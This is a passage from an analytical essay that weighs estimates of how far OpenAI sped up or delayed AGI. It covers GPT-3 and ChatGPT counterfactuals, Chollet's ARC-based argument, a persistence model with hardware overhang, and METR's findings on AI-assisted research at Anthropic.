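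He also guessed, "wildly", that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. His guess for his own effect was that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. At 0.3%, he and the people ranked above him would together account for at least 3% of the field's speed if he was eleventh, and at least 30% if he was hundredth. A few dozen people may therefore account for much of the field's speed, and if OpenAI had more than its share of them, an estimate based on headcount will understate its effect.

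GPT-3 shows how badly the formula can mislead. Cottier estimated that a core team of 25 people worked on the project for 92 days. If there were 1,000 frontier researchers at the time (also a made-up number), the formula implies that losing those 25 people for 92 days would have set the field back by slightly less than one day. Yet DeepMind, the fastest rival, needed seven months to match the model after reading about it. The formula spreads the team's work evenly over everything the field was doing, so it can't account for a project that changed what everybody else worked on.

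### The estimate of three to seven years

The LessWrong commenter replied to Critch that progress towards AGI depends mostly on new insights and on trying old but expensive ideas, and much less on cheaper computing. The commenter thought scaling up GPT-2 and investing in RLHF were two such steps that hardly anyone else would have taken in the near term.

The commenter chose ChatGPT as the milestone because that was when the world started paying attention to AI. They reasoned that after that, building bigger language models was an obvious step, and a model as good as GPT-4 would follow within three years. All of the estimated delay therefore comes before the first popular chatbot.

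A simple model shows the assumptions behind an estimate of three to seven years. Suppose that five other organisations could have trained a model like GPT-3, and that each had a 3% chance of deciding to do so in any given year. The chance that at least one of them would decide to is then 14% in any one year and 50% over 4.6 years. For the chance to reach 50% after three years, each organisation would need a yearly chance of 4.5%, and for seven years, 2%.

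Those chances are low but not absurd for 2020. But the number of organisations would not have stayed at five, because training was getting cheaper. Cottier counted roughly ten developers of such models up to August 2022 and expected about 20 more over the next two years, even after allowing for the shortage of skilled people. If the number of capable organisations triples every two years, the wait for an even chance falls from 4.6 years to 2.3. Cottier's forecast was for a world with GPT-3, and without that example the number might have grown more slowly.

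Another commenter under Critch's post thought that Google and others were probably only about six months away from releasing their own chatbots. This is compatible with the estimate of three to seven years, which is for a history without GPT-3. By late 2022, Google had already spent two and a half years learning from GPT-3.

We can combine the two steps using figures from earlier sections. Cottier's dates and his guess about the speed-up imply that GPT-3 came about 20 months early, with a range of 15 to 32 months. Pichai's longer answer adds nine months for Google's chatbot in a world with GPT-3 but without ChatGPT. If everything after GPT-3 had been delayed as much as GPT-3, a popular chatbot would have come about 29 months late, with a range of about two to three and a half years. That only just reaches the bottom of the commenter's range. The total doesn't include any extra time Google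 would have needed to develop RLHF without OpenAI's publications, so it could be higher.

The top of the range is much harder to defend. A seven-year delay from ChatGPT's release would last until November 2029. The commenter's altered history keeps GPT-2, so it probably also keeps Meena, Google's chatbot from January 2020. Google and everyone else would then have gone almost ten years without turning such a chatbot into a popular product, while the chips needed to improve it became steadily cheaper.

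The commenter gave OpenAI no credit for releasing its models, reasoning that nearly any company with such a product would have done the same. Google was a counterexample, because it had not released PaLM as a product. The commenter expected this to change, and gave a 50% chance that Google would have a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025.

Bard had already been open to the public for two months when Critch published his post on 24 May 2023. The commenter may not have thought Bard good enough to count. By the stricter standard of matching GPT-4, Google succeeded in May 2024, which fits the forecast well. But the forecast was about a company that had just been through a "code red" over ChatGPT, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what Google would have done without that pressure.

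### Who could have made the bets, and who would have

The evidence that few organisations *could* have made OpenAI's bets is weak, at least for the large companies. Cottier put GPT-3's core team at 25 people, counting everyone directly involved in making the model and running standard tests on it. He thought the count might be off by half in either direction. He counted 11 for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. Google and DeepMind could easily have found 25 suitable people.

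Money was a higher barrier in 2020, but that barrier fell quickly. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million and the computing for OPT-175B cost $6 million, including trial runs and preliminary experiments. He also thought money could partly make up for a lack of skill. At 2022 prices, he estimated, a team with $10 million for computing could replicate GPT-3 with four people who had two years of experience between them on models with billions of parameters. With $1 million, only a top laboratory could do it. These figures come from a simple theoretical model that he was 70% confident in, and the four-person team would have depended on free software that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

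The evidence is better that few organisations *would* have made the bets. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, recalls that GPT-3's paper met with "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate benchmark gains. Opinion changed over the next six months, as people saw what the model could do. If many researchers thought GPT-3 a waste of money even after reading the results, a company would have been hard to persuade to pay for it beforehand. But public scoffing is a poor guide to what laboratories were planning. Nearly three months after the paper, a forum commenter observed that no one had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG from that February, but DeepMind finished Gopher before the end of the year.

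RLHF also had few supporters at first. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. OpenAI's prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and Christiano's plans took about two and a half times as long as he expected. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A company interested only in products might well have given up after the first prototype.

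The bets on scaling and RLHF were also connected. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has said that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that they weren't yet smart enough for RLHF. A colleague added that the scaling work was done in the safety team Amodei had started, partly because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help others take it seriously. Since a laboratory that cared enough about one bet had a reason to pursue the other, it would be a mistake to treat them as independent and multiply their chances.

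How rare that reason was depends on where these people would otherwise have worked. If safety-minded researchers were the ones who pushed for large language models, some of them would probably have argued for the same projects at Google or DeepMind had OpenAI never existed. Irving's move to DeepMind in 2019 is a small example. But as a few enthusiasts inside a large company, they would have needed their managers' permission to spend millions of dollars, which they had at OpenAI.

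Others doubted that the bet on scale required enthusiasts. In a discussion of GPT-3, one forum commenter argued that other companies could have scaled up gradually, since models had been getting bigger without OpenAI and hardware was getting cheaper. Meena's record-setting size supports this, although its designers drew on OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of what OpenAI's people could do elsewhere. A commenter on Cottier's research noted that Anthropic had the people who made GPT-3, and guessed that it had matched the model internally by mid-2021, about six months after its founding. The commenter also thought that Redwood Research, a small safety organisation that had never trained a large language model from scratch, could probably reproduce GPT-3 because some of its staff had worked at OpenAI.

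If the guess about Anthropic is right, most of the ability to build GPT-3 moved there with the people who left OpenAI. This supports the assumption that OpenAI's researchers could have done the same work at other laboratories, but it doesn't show that anyone would have let them. By 2021 Anthropic's founders knew that the approach worked and could point investors to GPT-3. One of Anthropic's early investors has argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start. That is plausible for people who had just built GPT-3, but much less plausible for the same people in 2018.

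For comparison with the estimates for OpenAI, a forum commenter guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines by three to five months over the previous nine months. The commenter's main reason was that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor.

This effect is very large. It would mean that the field did in nine months what would otherwise have taken 12 to 14, so Anthropic sped up the field's progress by 33–56%. With an elasticity of 0.4, Anthropic would have had to employ between half and two thirds of all frontier researchers to do that by its own work. The commenter was plainly thinking of rivalry instead, in which a small company makes a larger one hurry. If OpenAI had sped up the field at the same rate for seven years, the total would be 28 to 47 months, which overlaps with the lower part of the three-to-seven-year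 range. Nobody has proposed that extrapolation, and for most of those years OpenAI had no product on the market that could have made Google hurry.

The essayist whom the commenter was answering thought the estimate was too high. From what he had read, OpenAI had rushed out some features in ChatGPT that it would otherwise have released with GPT-4, and he thought the comparison should assume the same release date for GPT-4. In that case, Anthropic brought the public's discovery of chatbots forward by at most the 15 weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also thought it was "a big leap" to infer from a product's earlier release that transformative AI would arrive earlier by the same amount.

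They also disagreed about the number of serious competitors. The essay's author expected many, and so thought that removing one would change little. The commenter replied that almost nobody else had released anything as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The commenter also distrusted arguments that someone else would have done the same anyway, because a new competitor encourages others to invest. The commenter's view fits 2023 better, since no rival matched GPT-4 for about a year, but by 2026 leads lasted only weeks, which would support the essay's author.

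We can't add the three to five months by which Anthropic brought frontier AI forward to OpenAI's own effect. Anthropic had that effect by putting pressure on OpenAI, which would also be missing from the world we are comparing with.

### The whole company, since 2024

Chollet's June 2024 claim of a delay seems to be the only number a prominent researcher has since put on OpenAI's overall effect, and nobody seems to have given one under oath. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the AI race he had hoped to slow down. Musk knows why the founders acted, but he now runs a competing company, xAI, and the article gives no figure in months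 or years.

His account of OpenAI's purpose is still useful because it concerns competition, which the share calculation leaves out. He said he had backed the company to offset Google's near-total control of AI. If Google was that dominant, then without OpenAI the field would have lacked its main source of competition as well as some researchers. A commenter on Critch's post imagined that in that case DeepMind might have worked "quietly and slowly" towards AGI, with little public or market excitement. The commenter also thought OpenAI might be responsible, directly or indirectly, for Microsoft's interest in AI and for Google's decision to merge DeepMind with its other AI team.

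*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world without OpenAI or DeepMind, in which Google's other AI team, Microsoft and a handful of Chinese laboratories do most of the research. Companies still discover that larger neural networks work better, but they buy the chips and convert their data centres years later than they did in reality. The essay explains the length of these delays only by slower investment, so it illustrates the argument from rare bets without adding evidence for it.

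In a forum discussion after GPT-4's release, one participant suggested an even longer delay. They were fairly confident that no major organisation outside the three leading AGI laboratories had a solid plan for reaching AGI, and thought that without those three, AGI might take a few decades longer. Another participant replied that Meta and the startup Inflection AI were also trying, and that staff from the three laboratories would found new companies if their employers closed.

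The reply has held up better, since DeepSeek and xAI have trailed the leading laboratories by only a short time. Closing those laboratories in 2023 would therefore probably not have delayed frontier AI by decades. We can't infer the same about never founding OpenAI, because DeepSeek and xAI both started after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown what to build.

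## The claim that OpenAI delayed AGI

François Chollet agrees that OpenAI showed everyone what to build, but he thinks it was the wrong thing. In 2019 he introduced ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), a set of visual puzzles meant as an IQ test for machines. When Patel interviewed him in June 2024, he was launching a prize of just over a million dollars for solving it with Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier. Knoop complained that the big laboratories had become secretive. Chollet agreed, said that OpenAI had "single-handedly changed the game", and put the damage at five to ten years. He gave two reasons and no calculation. Written out in full, the argument is:

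1. OpenAI caused frontier laboratories to stop publishing their research.
2. It set off a rush into large language models, which took people and money from everything else.
3. Language models do not lead to AGI. Chollet called them "more of an off-ramp".
4. Work that could have led to AGI has therefore lost five to ten years.

Chollet's figure is partly a forecast. He said that four years before the interview "everything was just openly shared", which places the start of the delay at about the time GPT-3 came out. Even if all progress towards AGI had stopped then, the field would have lost only four years by June 2024. The rest of the loss had to come later, as researchers kept working on language models, so results since the interview are relevant to his claim.

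### Publication

Chollet is right that companies now explain much less about their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper gave GPT-3's size and training data, but its GPT-4 paper, as Knoop told Patel, contained no technical detail. Knoop said the same of Google's Gemini paper, especially the part about handling very long texts. He pointed out that the field had gotten the transformer, the network design behind all these models, through open sharing.

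But frontier research became secretive more gradually, and less completely, than Chollet suggested. Well before GPT-4, OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights and DeepMind had waited a year to disclose Gopher. In 2024 the major laboratories were still publishing research on test-time compute, and Meta and DeepSeek were releasing the weights of models close to the frontier.

Other laboratories would probably have become secretive anyway once language models were worth money, so on this view OpenAI only brought the secrecy forward. Google explained how it built PaLM in 2022, when it had less reason for secrecy because it had no plan to sell the model and no popular chatbot threatened its search business. If Google had launched the first popular chatbot itself, it too would have had reason to hide its methods from competitors.

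Suppose that secrecy began *T* years earlier because of OpenAI, and that a secretive field moves at a fraction *r* of the speed of an open one. During those years the field misses $(1-r)T$ years of open progress, which it then has to make up at the slower speed:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{(1-r)\,T}{r}$$

The sum of Cottier's and Pichai's figures above implies that a popular chatbot arrived about 29 months early. If secrecy also began 29 months early and slows the field by a fifth, it delays AGI by about seven months. To delay AGI by five years, secrecy would have to slow the field by two thirds.

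Chollet's two reasons also work against each other. If language models are an off-ramp, then hiding how to build them slows progress towards AGI very little, and might even keep some researchers from taking it. Secrecy does serious harm only if laboratories also hide work on other approaches. Chollet did say that the big laboratories had tried ARC and kept quiet about their bad results, but he attributed this to people publishing only positive results, a habit researchers had long before OpenAI.

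### People and money

Chollet said that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled that in 2015 or 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

Taken literally, his number weakens the complaint. If the field has grown a thousandfold and 99% of it now works on language models, the other 1% is still ten times as large as the whole field was in 2015. The hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is nearly five times what it was in 2022. If research budgets have grown in proportion, other approaches could have lost almost four fifths of their share of funding and still receive as much money as in 2022. Nobody seems to have measured what share they receive.

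Some people turned to other approaches because of language models. Knoop told Patel that a January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, shocked him so much that he gave up running half of Zapier to do AI research. That led him back to ARC, and he helped fund the prize. Chollet later left Google to found an AI startup, according to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, an introduction to a talk he gave in August 2024. By 2026 the prize money for the newest version of his test had reached $2 million.

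A lack of money may not have held back the other approaches. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a program they wrote without any neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the best neural system from the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53%. If two people could do this so cheaply, others had probably overlooked good ideas, as Chollet suspected. But they also used Claude to help with their code and research, so large language models were of some use to people working on other approaches.

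Chollet also gave Patel an explanation for ARC's neglect that doesn't involve OpenAI. He said researchers flock to a benchmark after some group makes a first breakthrough on it, and ARC was too hard for that to happen. ARC had been available for three years before ChatGPT was released.

### Whether language models lead to AGI

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. In his account, a language model stores a huge number of small programs and fetches the one that fits the question. A larger model stores more of them and is more useful, but is no better at a task for which it has no stored program. He told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new.

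Chollet proposed combining neural networks with program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple logical operations until it finds a program that reproduces the examples it was given. This search needs only one or two examples, but the number of possible combinations quickly becomes enormous. Chollet wanted neural networks to suggest where to look, much as intuition guides a chess player. Patel replied that optimists expected to add this kind of deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years. Chollet thought adding it was "the very hard and unobvious part", and agreed that results would settle the matter.

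These are the main results since then, with GPT-3 and GPT-4o for comparison. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, appeared in March 2026.

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best systems | December 2025 | 40–50% |
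| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's setup |

In June 2024 Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on the original test within a year. o3 did so six months later, though only with the larger amount of compute. Chollet said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

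He still thought he had been right about plain language models. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he pointed out that GPT-4.5, though far larger than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on the original puzzles, where people score above 95%. He credited the progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes itself or its approach while working on a problem. He had already seen this method succeed by the time of Patel's interview, when the best system on ARC was a small language model that its developer, Jack Cole, retrained on the spot for every puzzle. It scored 35%, and Chollet said that without the retraining such a model would get 1–2%.

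The scores on ARC-AGI-2 impressed him less. In a press article copied into the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he estimated that OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 on training models for that test, using puzzles generated from the public ones. He called this "preemptive brute forcing". He had already told Patel that a high score would not count if it came from training on millions of similar puzzles.

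Developers cannot prepare for ARC-AGI-3 so easily. It puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number needed by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. The ratio is squared, so a system that needs twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit. Models did badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

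GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Its two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's harness passes on only the notes the model saves, while OpenAI's also preserves its earlier reasoning. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect, because with ARC Prize's harness Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%. The forum user intenex quotes an ARC Prize estimate that Sol would have scored around 30% with OpenAI's harness.

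By Chollet's standard of June 2024, this is strong evidence that systems built on language models are on the path to AGI. He seems to have taken it seriously. In February 2026 he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. In September he said progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated", in a comment quoted in the thread that intenex started. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his old remark a month later without these updates.

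*Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (Ganglani, 2026) notes that ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games covers few skills. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of pure neural networks, expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. But his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls Astra's use of symbolic models "extraordinarily vindicating" for people who had argued that neural networks needed something similar.

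Chollet could fairly say the same, since Astra's written rules resemble the hybrid he described to Patel, and making models larger was not enough. But this defence of his views on language models weakens his claim that OpenAI delayed AGI. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after the interview, and developers have since added the missing abilities to language models instead of starting again. His own design also needed neural networks for knowledge and intuition, so much of the money spent on language models paid for something he thought AGI would require.

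The dates are also a problem for Chollet's estimate that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, says Astra already qualifies as AGI. If he is right, Chollet's estimate implies that AGI would otherwise have arrived between September 2016 and September 2021, which is not believable. If AGI arrives in 2030, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025, and only the later end of that range is conceivable. The estimate is plausible only if AGI is far away, so it becomes less plausible each time Chollet brings his forecast forward. A delay of a year or two would still be consistent with either date.

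### Why the other methods cannot detect a delay

Cottier's lags, the trend in training compute and Epoch's capabilities index all measure progress in language models, so they cannot show whether another approach would have reached AGI sooner.

AGI arrives when the fastest approach gets there. Suppose that without OpenAI, language models would lead to AGI in 2035 and program search in 2030. With OpenAI, language models get there in 2033, but program search loses its best people and would take until 2040. Then

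$$A = \min(2035, 2030) - \min(2033, 2040) = -3\ \text{years}$$

Someone who looked only at language models would correctly find that OpenAI had sped them up by two years, but would miss that AGI came three years late.

To test Chollet's claim directly, we would need to know when another approach would have reached AGI with the people and money it lost (2030 in this example). Benchmark scores can show that an approach has stalled. For example, GPT models went from 0% to 5% on ARC between 2020 and 2024, although GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. But the scores don't show how far program search would have got in those four years with OpenAI's budget.

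The ARC Prize competition gives a rough idea of what people can do without such budgets. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the December 2026 results, using open-source systems that run offline. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, against 24.03% for the best entry a year earlier. Small teams can therefore still make very fast progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI left no room for them. Chollet's case would be stronger if the winners owed nothing to language-model research. Case and Danger's program, which used no neural network, scored far below them.

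## Why an earlier model need not mean an equally earlier AGI

Even if Chollet is wrong and language models do lead to AGI, bringing them forward need not bring AGI forward by the same amount. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months early. That could make AGI early by 11 months, by a few weeks or by more than a year. The answer depends on *persistence*, the share of an advance at an early milestone that is still there at a later one. If we call it *p*, then

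$$A_{\text{AGI}} = p \times A_{\text{milestone}}$$

If *p* is 0.1, an 11-month advance shrinks to about five weeks by the time AGI arrives. If *p* is 1, all 11 months remain. If *p* is 1.5, the advance grows to 16.5 months.

Nobody seems to have published a value for *p* in OpenAI's case, but anyone who infers an earlier AGI from an earlier chatbot has to assume one. Small losses also compound. If 80% of an advance survives from each milestone to the next, about a third is left after five milestones.

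### Cheap computing or new ideas

The LessWrong commenter who estimated three to seven years described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, the date of AGI depends only on when computing becomes cheap enough. OpenAI can still bring GPT-3 or ChatGPT forward by spending more than anyone else, but this doesn't make AGI arrive earlier, so *p* is 0. The commenter thought OpenAI's work would be purely beneficial in this world, because researchers would get early models to study and the public would get a warning.

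In the other world, the price of computing does not affect when AGI arrives. AGI comes at the end of a series of steps, such as the transformer, RLHF and the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which the field takes roughly in order. Taking one step early therefore brings everything after it, including AGI, forward by the same amount, so *p* is 1.

The commenter called both worlds false, because developers can make up for weaker methods with more computing and for less computing with better methods, but thought the real world was closer to the second. To model a case between the two, suppose that AGI requires a fixed amount of progress, and that better methods supply a share *m* of it while more computing supplies the rest, both at steady rates. If OpenAI moves the methods forward by *A* and computing stays on schedule, AGI comes *m* × *A* earlier, so *p* equals *m*. Epoch AI attributes about a third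 of past improvement in language models to methods. With that share, an 11-month advance in methods would bring AGI forward by less than four months.

But computing may not stay on schedule, because companies decide how much to buy. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If we assume that a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, spending must have grown about 3.2-fold a year to account for the rest. Cheaper chips would then account for only about 15% of progress. If OpenAI brought forward both the methods and the spending, *p* would be about 0.85, and just over nine of the 11 months would remain.

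So the commenter's view is largely right if companies were waiting for someone to show that large models were worth the money. If they would have raised their budgets on the same dates anyway, *p* is nearer a third. Google's PaLM gives some support to the lower figure. GPT-3 was four months ahead of the trend from Meena, but two years later PaLM, the largest rival model, was slightly behind it. GPT-3's lead therefore had no visible effect on PaLM, though Google might have fallen further behind without GPT-3's example.

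Persistence also affects how much time people have to study language models before AGI. In the discussion under Critch's post, one participant argued that most alignment research done before language models would have been unproductive, because researchers had the wrong idea of what advanced AI would be like. Another suggested counting only "preparation time", which starts when researchers can make real technical progress. If that time starts with language models, OpenAI changed it by (1 − *p*) × *A*. For an 11-month advance, that is a gain of about ten months if *p* is 0.1, no change if *p* is 1, and a loss of five and a half months if *p* is 1.5. The second participant guessed that language models come a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. That would put *p* close to 1.

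### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that is available but unused, which can make later progress rapid. If a slow start creates an overhang, the field can make up much of the lost time.

Suppose that AGI requires training budgets 27 times as large as today's. In one scenario, companies triple their budgets every year from the start and reach AGI after three years. In another, nobody is interested for the first two years, and budgets stay flat. Companies then find they can afford far more computing than they are using, raise their budgets ninefold a year, and reach AGI after three and a half years. Starting two years earlier brought AGI forward by only six months, so *p* is 0.25. If AGI required budgets 81 times as large, both scenarios would reach it after four years, and *p* would be 0.

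The late starters also go through the whole increase in half the time, which leaves everyone else less time to react. In a 2022 forum comment, Christiano recalled that this was a fairly common argument and motivation for starting early in OpenAI's first years. He thought the effect was real, and guessed that it had done more good than all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years before. He still thought the argument for acceleration was wrong, because acceleration did more harm in other ways, including by leaving the safety community less time to grow.

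In the same comment, Christiano wrote that OpenAI had sped up AI meaningfully and had not thought enough about the harm of doing so, but that people on LessWrong "significantly" overestimated that harm. He didn't say how many months of acceleration he had in mind. He thought each month did less damage than many LessWrong users believed, and guessed that a full year would lower humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%. His view that the harm was overestimated therefore doesn't show that he thought the acceleration was short. The comment also doesn't mention ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022.

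The overhang argument assumes that the chips would exist whether or not anyone built large AI models. That was more reasonable in the late 2010s than it is now. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suspected that graphics chips had been used mainly for cryptocurrency for several years, and that investors now expected growth to come from AI. Since then, the hyperscalers have increased their capital spending nearly fivefold, largely to supply computing for AI. Without that demand, many of the chips and data centres would not exist, and a late starter would have to wait for them. An advance due to ChatGPT may therefore be more lasting than one due to OpenAI's early work.

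### When an advance can grow

For *p* to exceed 1, early success has to make the field faster from then on, in addition to giving it a head start. Suppose a model arrives 11 months early and the resulting excitement keeps the field 5% faster all the way to AGI. If the remaining work would otherwise have taken five years, the higher speed saves almost three more months. AGI then comes about 14 months early, and *p* is about 1.3.

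This could happen through revenue, which pays for more computing, which helps to produce models that earn more revenue. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. But the growth rate rose mainly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year.

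AI can also speed up the research that produces the next AI. The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that help from AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back.

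This kind of feedback keeps an advance from shrinking when progress speeds up, but it does not by itself push *p* above 1. Suppose that progress doubles in speed once AI reaches a certain ability. If OpenAI brought that ability forward by 11 months, the doubling and AGI both come 11 months earlier, so *p* is 1. If progress instead doubles in speed on a fixed date, for a reason unrelated to AI's ability, the extra progress that took 11 months at the old speed would take only five and a half at the new one, so *p* falls to 0.5.

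Feedback can raise *p* above 1 when combined with extra money. When human talent limits progress, extra money speeds it up only a little. Once AI does much of the research, a company can get more research done by buying more computing, so each extra dollar speeds up progress more. If OpenAI permanently increased investment in AI, that increase would speed up progress more now than it did in 2023.

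The strength of the feedback is uncertain. METR measured Anthropic's progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure is the most relevant here because how much earlier AGI arrives depends on the whole field. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

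Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old speed.

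METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up has also met with criticism. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing to test their ideas, separately from the computing that trains the final model. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

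In this model, doubling a company's software progress with labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company increases R&D compute by the same factor as labour, it needs only twice as much of each. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase both, and that AI's share of the speed-up then falls below half. METR's figure of 80% of a doubling means that AI adds 80% to the old speed. If AI instead accounts for half of the field-wide speed-up of 1.4 times, it adds only 20%.

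Tadepalli's correction matters less for *p* than for forecasts of AI automating its own development, because R&D compute costs money that OpenAI may have helped attract.

A lead can shrink because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling the overall pace of progress without more computing requires methods to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research labour. She raises this to about ten times to account for the increasing difficulty. A field that is 11 months ahead has already made the easier discoveries. If it has no more researchers or computing than it would otherwise have had on that date, it will progress more slowly from there and lose part of its lead.

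Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds it plausible that computing will hold progress back later, though he thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing makes extra research labour nearly useless. He assumes that only labour growth has accelerated, which is wrong if Tadepalli is right about R&D compute. If computing does become a limit, the date of AGI would depend more on the price of computing, and *p* would fall.

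This evidence tells us little about GPT-3 because the acceleration came in late 2025, more than five years after GPT-3's release. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration. Even strong feedback can preserve only whatever remained of GPT-3's head start by then.

### Which estimates really conflict

Much of the ninetyfold gap between the estimates of four weeks and seven years arises because people imagined removing different things from history, dated different milestones and assumed different values of *p*.

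Christiano and Habryka both estimated how much the ChatGPT launch alone brought AGI forward. Their estimates already account for persistence, so multiplying them by *p* would count it twice. Dividing them by the 15 weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gives a rough implied *p* of about 0.1 to 0.3 for Christiano (1 to 4 weeks) and 0.5 to 1.1 for Habryka (8 to 16 weeks). They disagree on the same question, but only by a few months at most.

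The essayist who discussed Anthropic's effect on timelines gave a reason to expect a low *p* for ChatGPT. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the laboratories would have continued their research in the meantime. He also expected laboratories already active before ChatGPT to contribute a disproportionate share of later progress, even with much more money and talent entering the field.

Cottier's figures for GPT-3 and Pichai's for Google's chatbot can't be converted into AGI estimates without a value of *p*, so they don't conflict with Christiano's or Habryka's figures. The LessWrong commenter counted the whole delay to ChatGPT-like abilities as a delay to AGI, which assumes a *p* of 1, even though the commenter thinks the real world lies somewhere between the two extremes.

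The table shows how many months earlier AGI would come for four estimates of how much earlier an advance arrived. It includes a nearly complete loss of the time gained, the two middle values from the model above, and the example in which excitement makes the field 5% faster.

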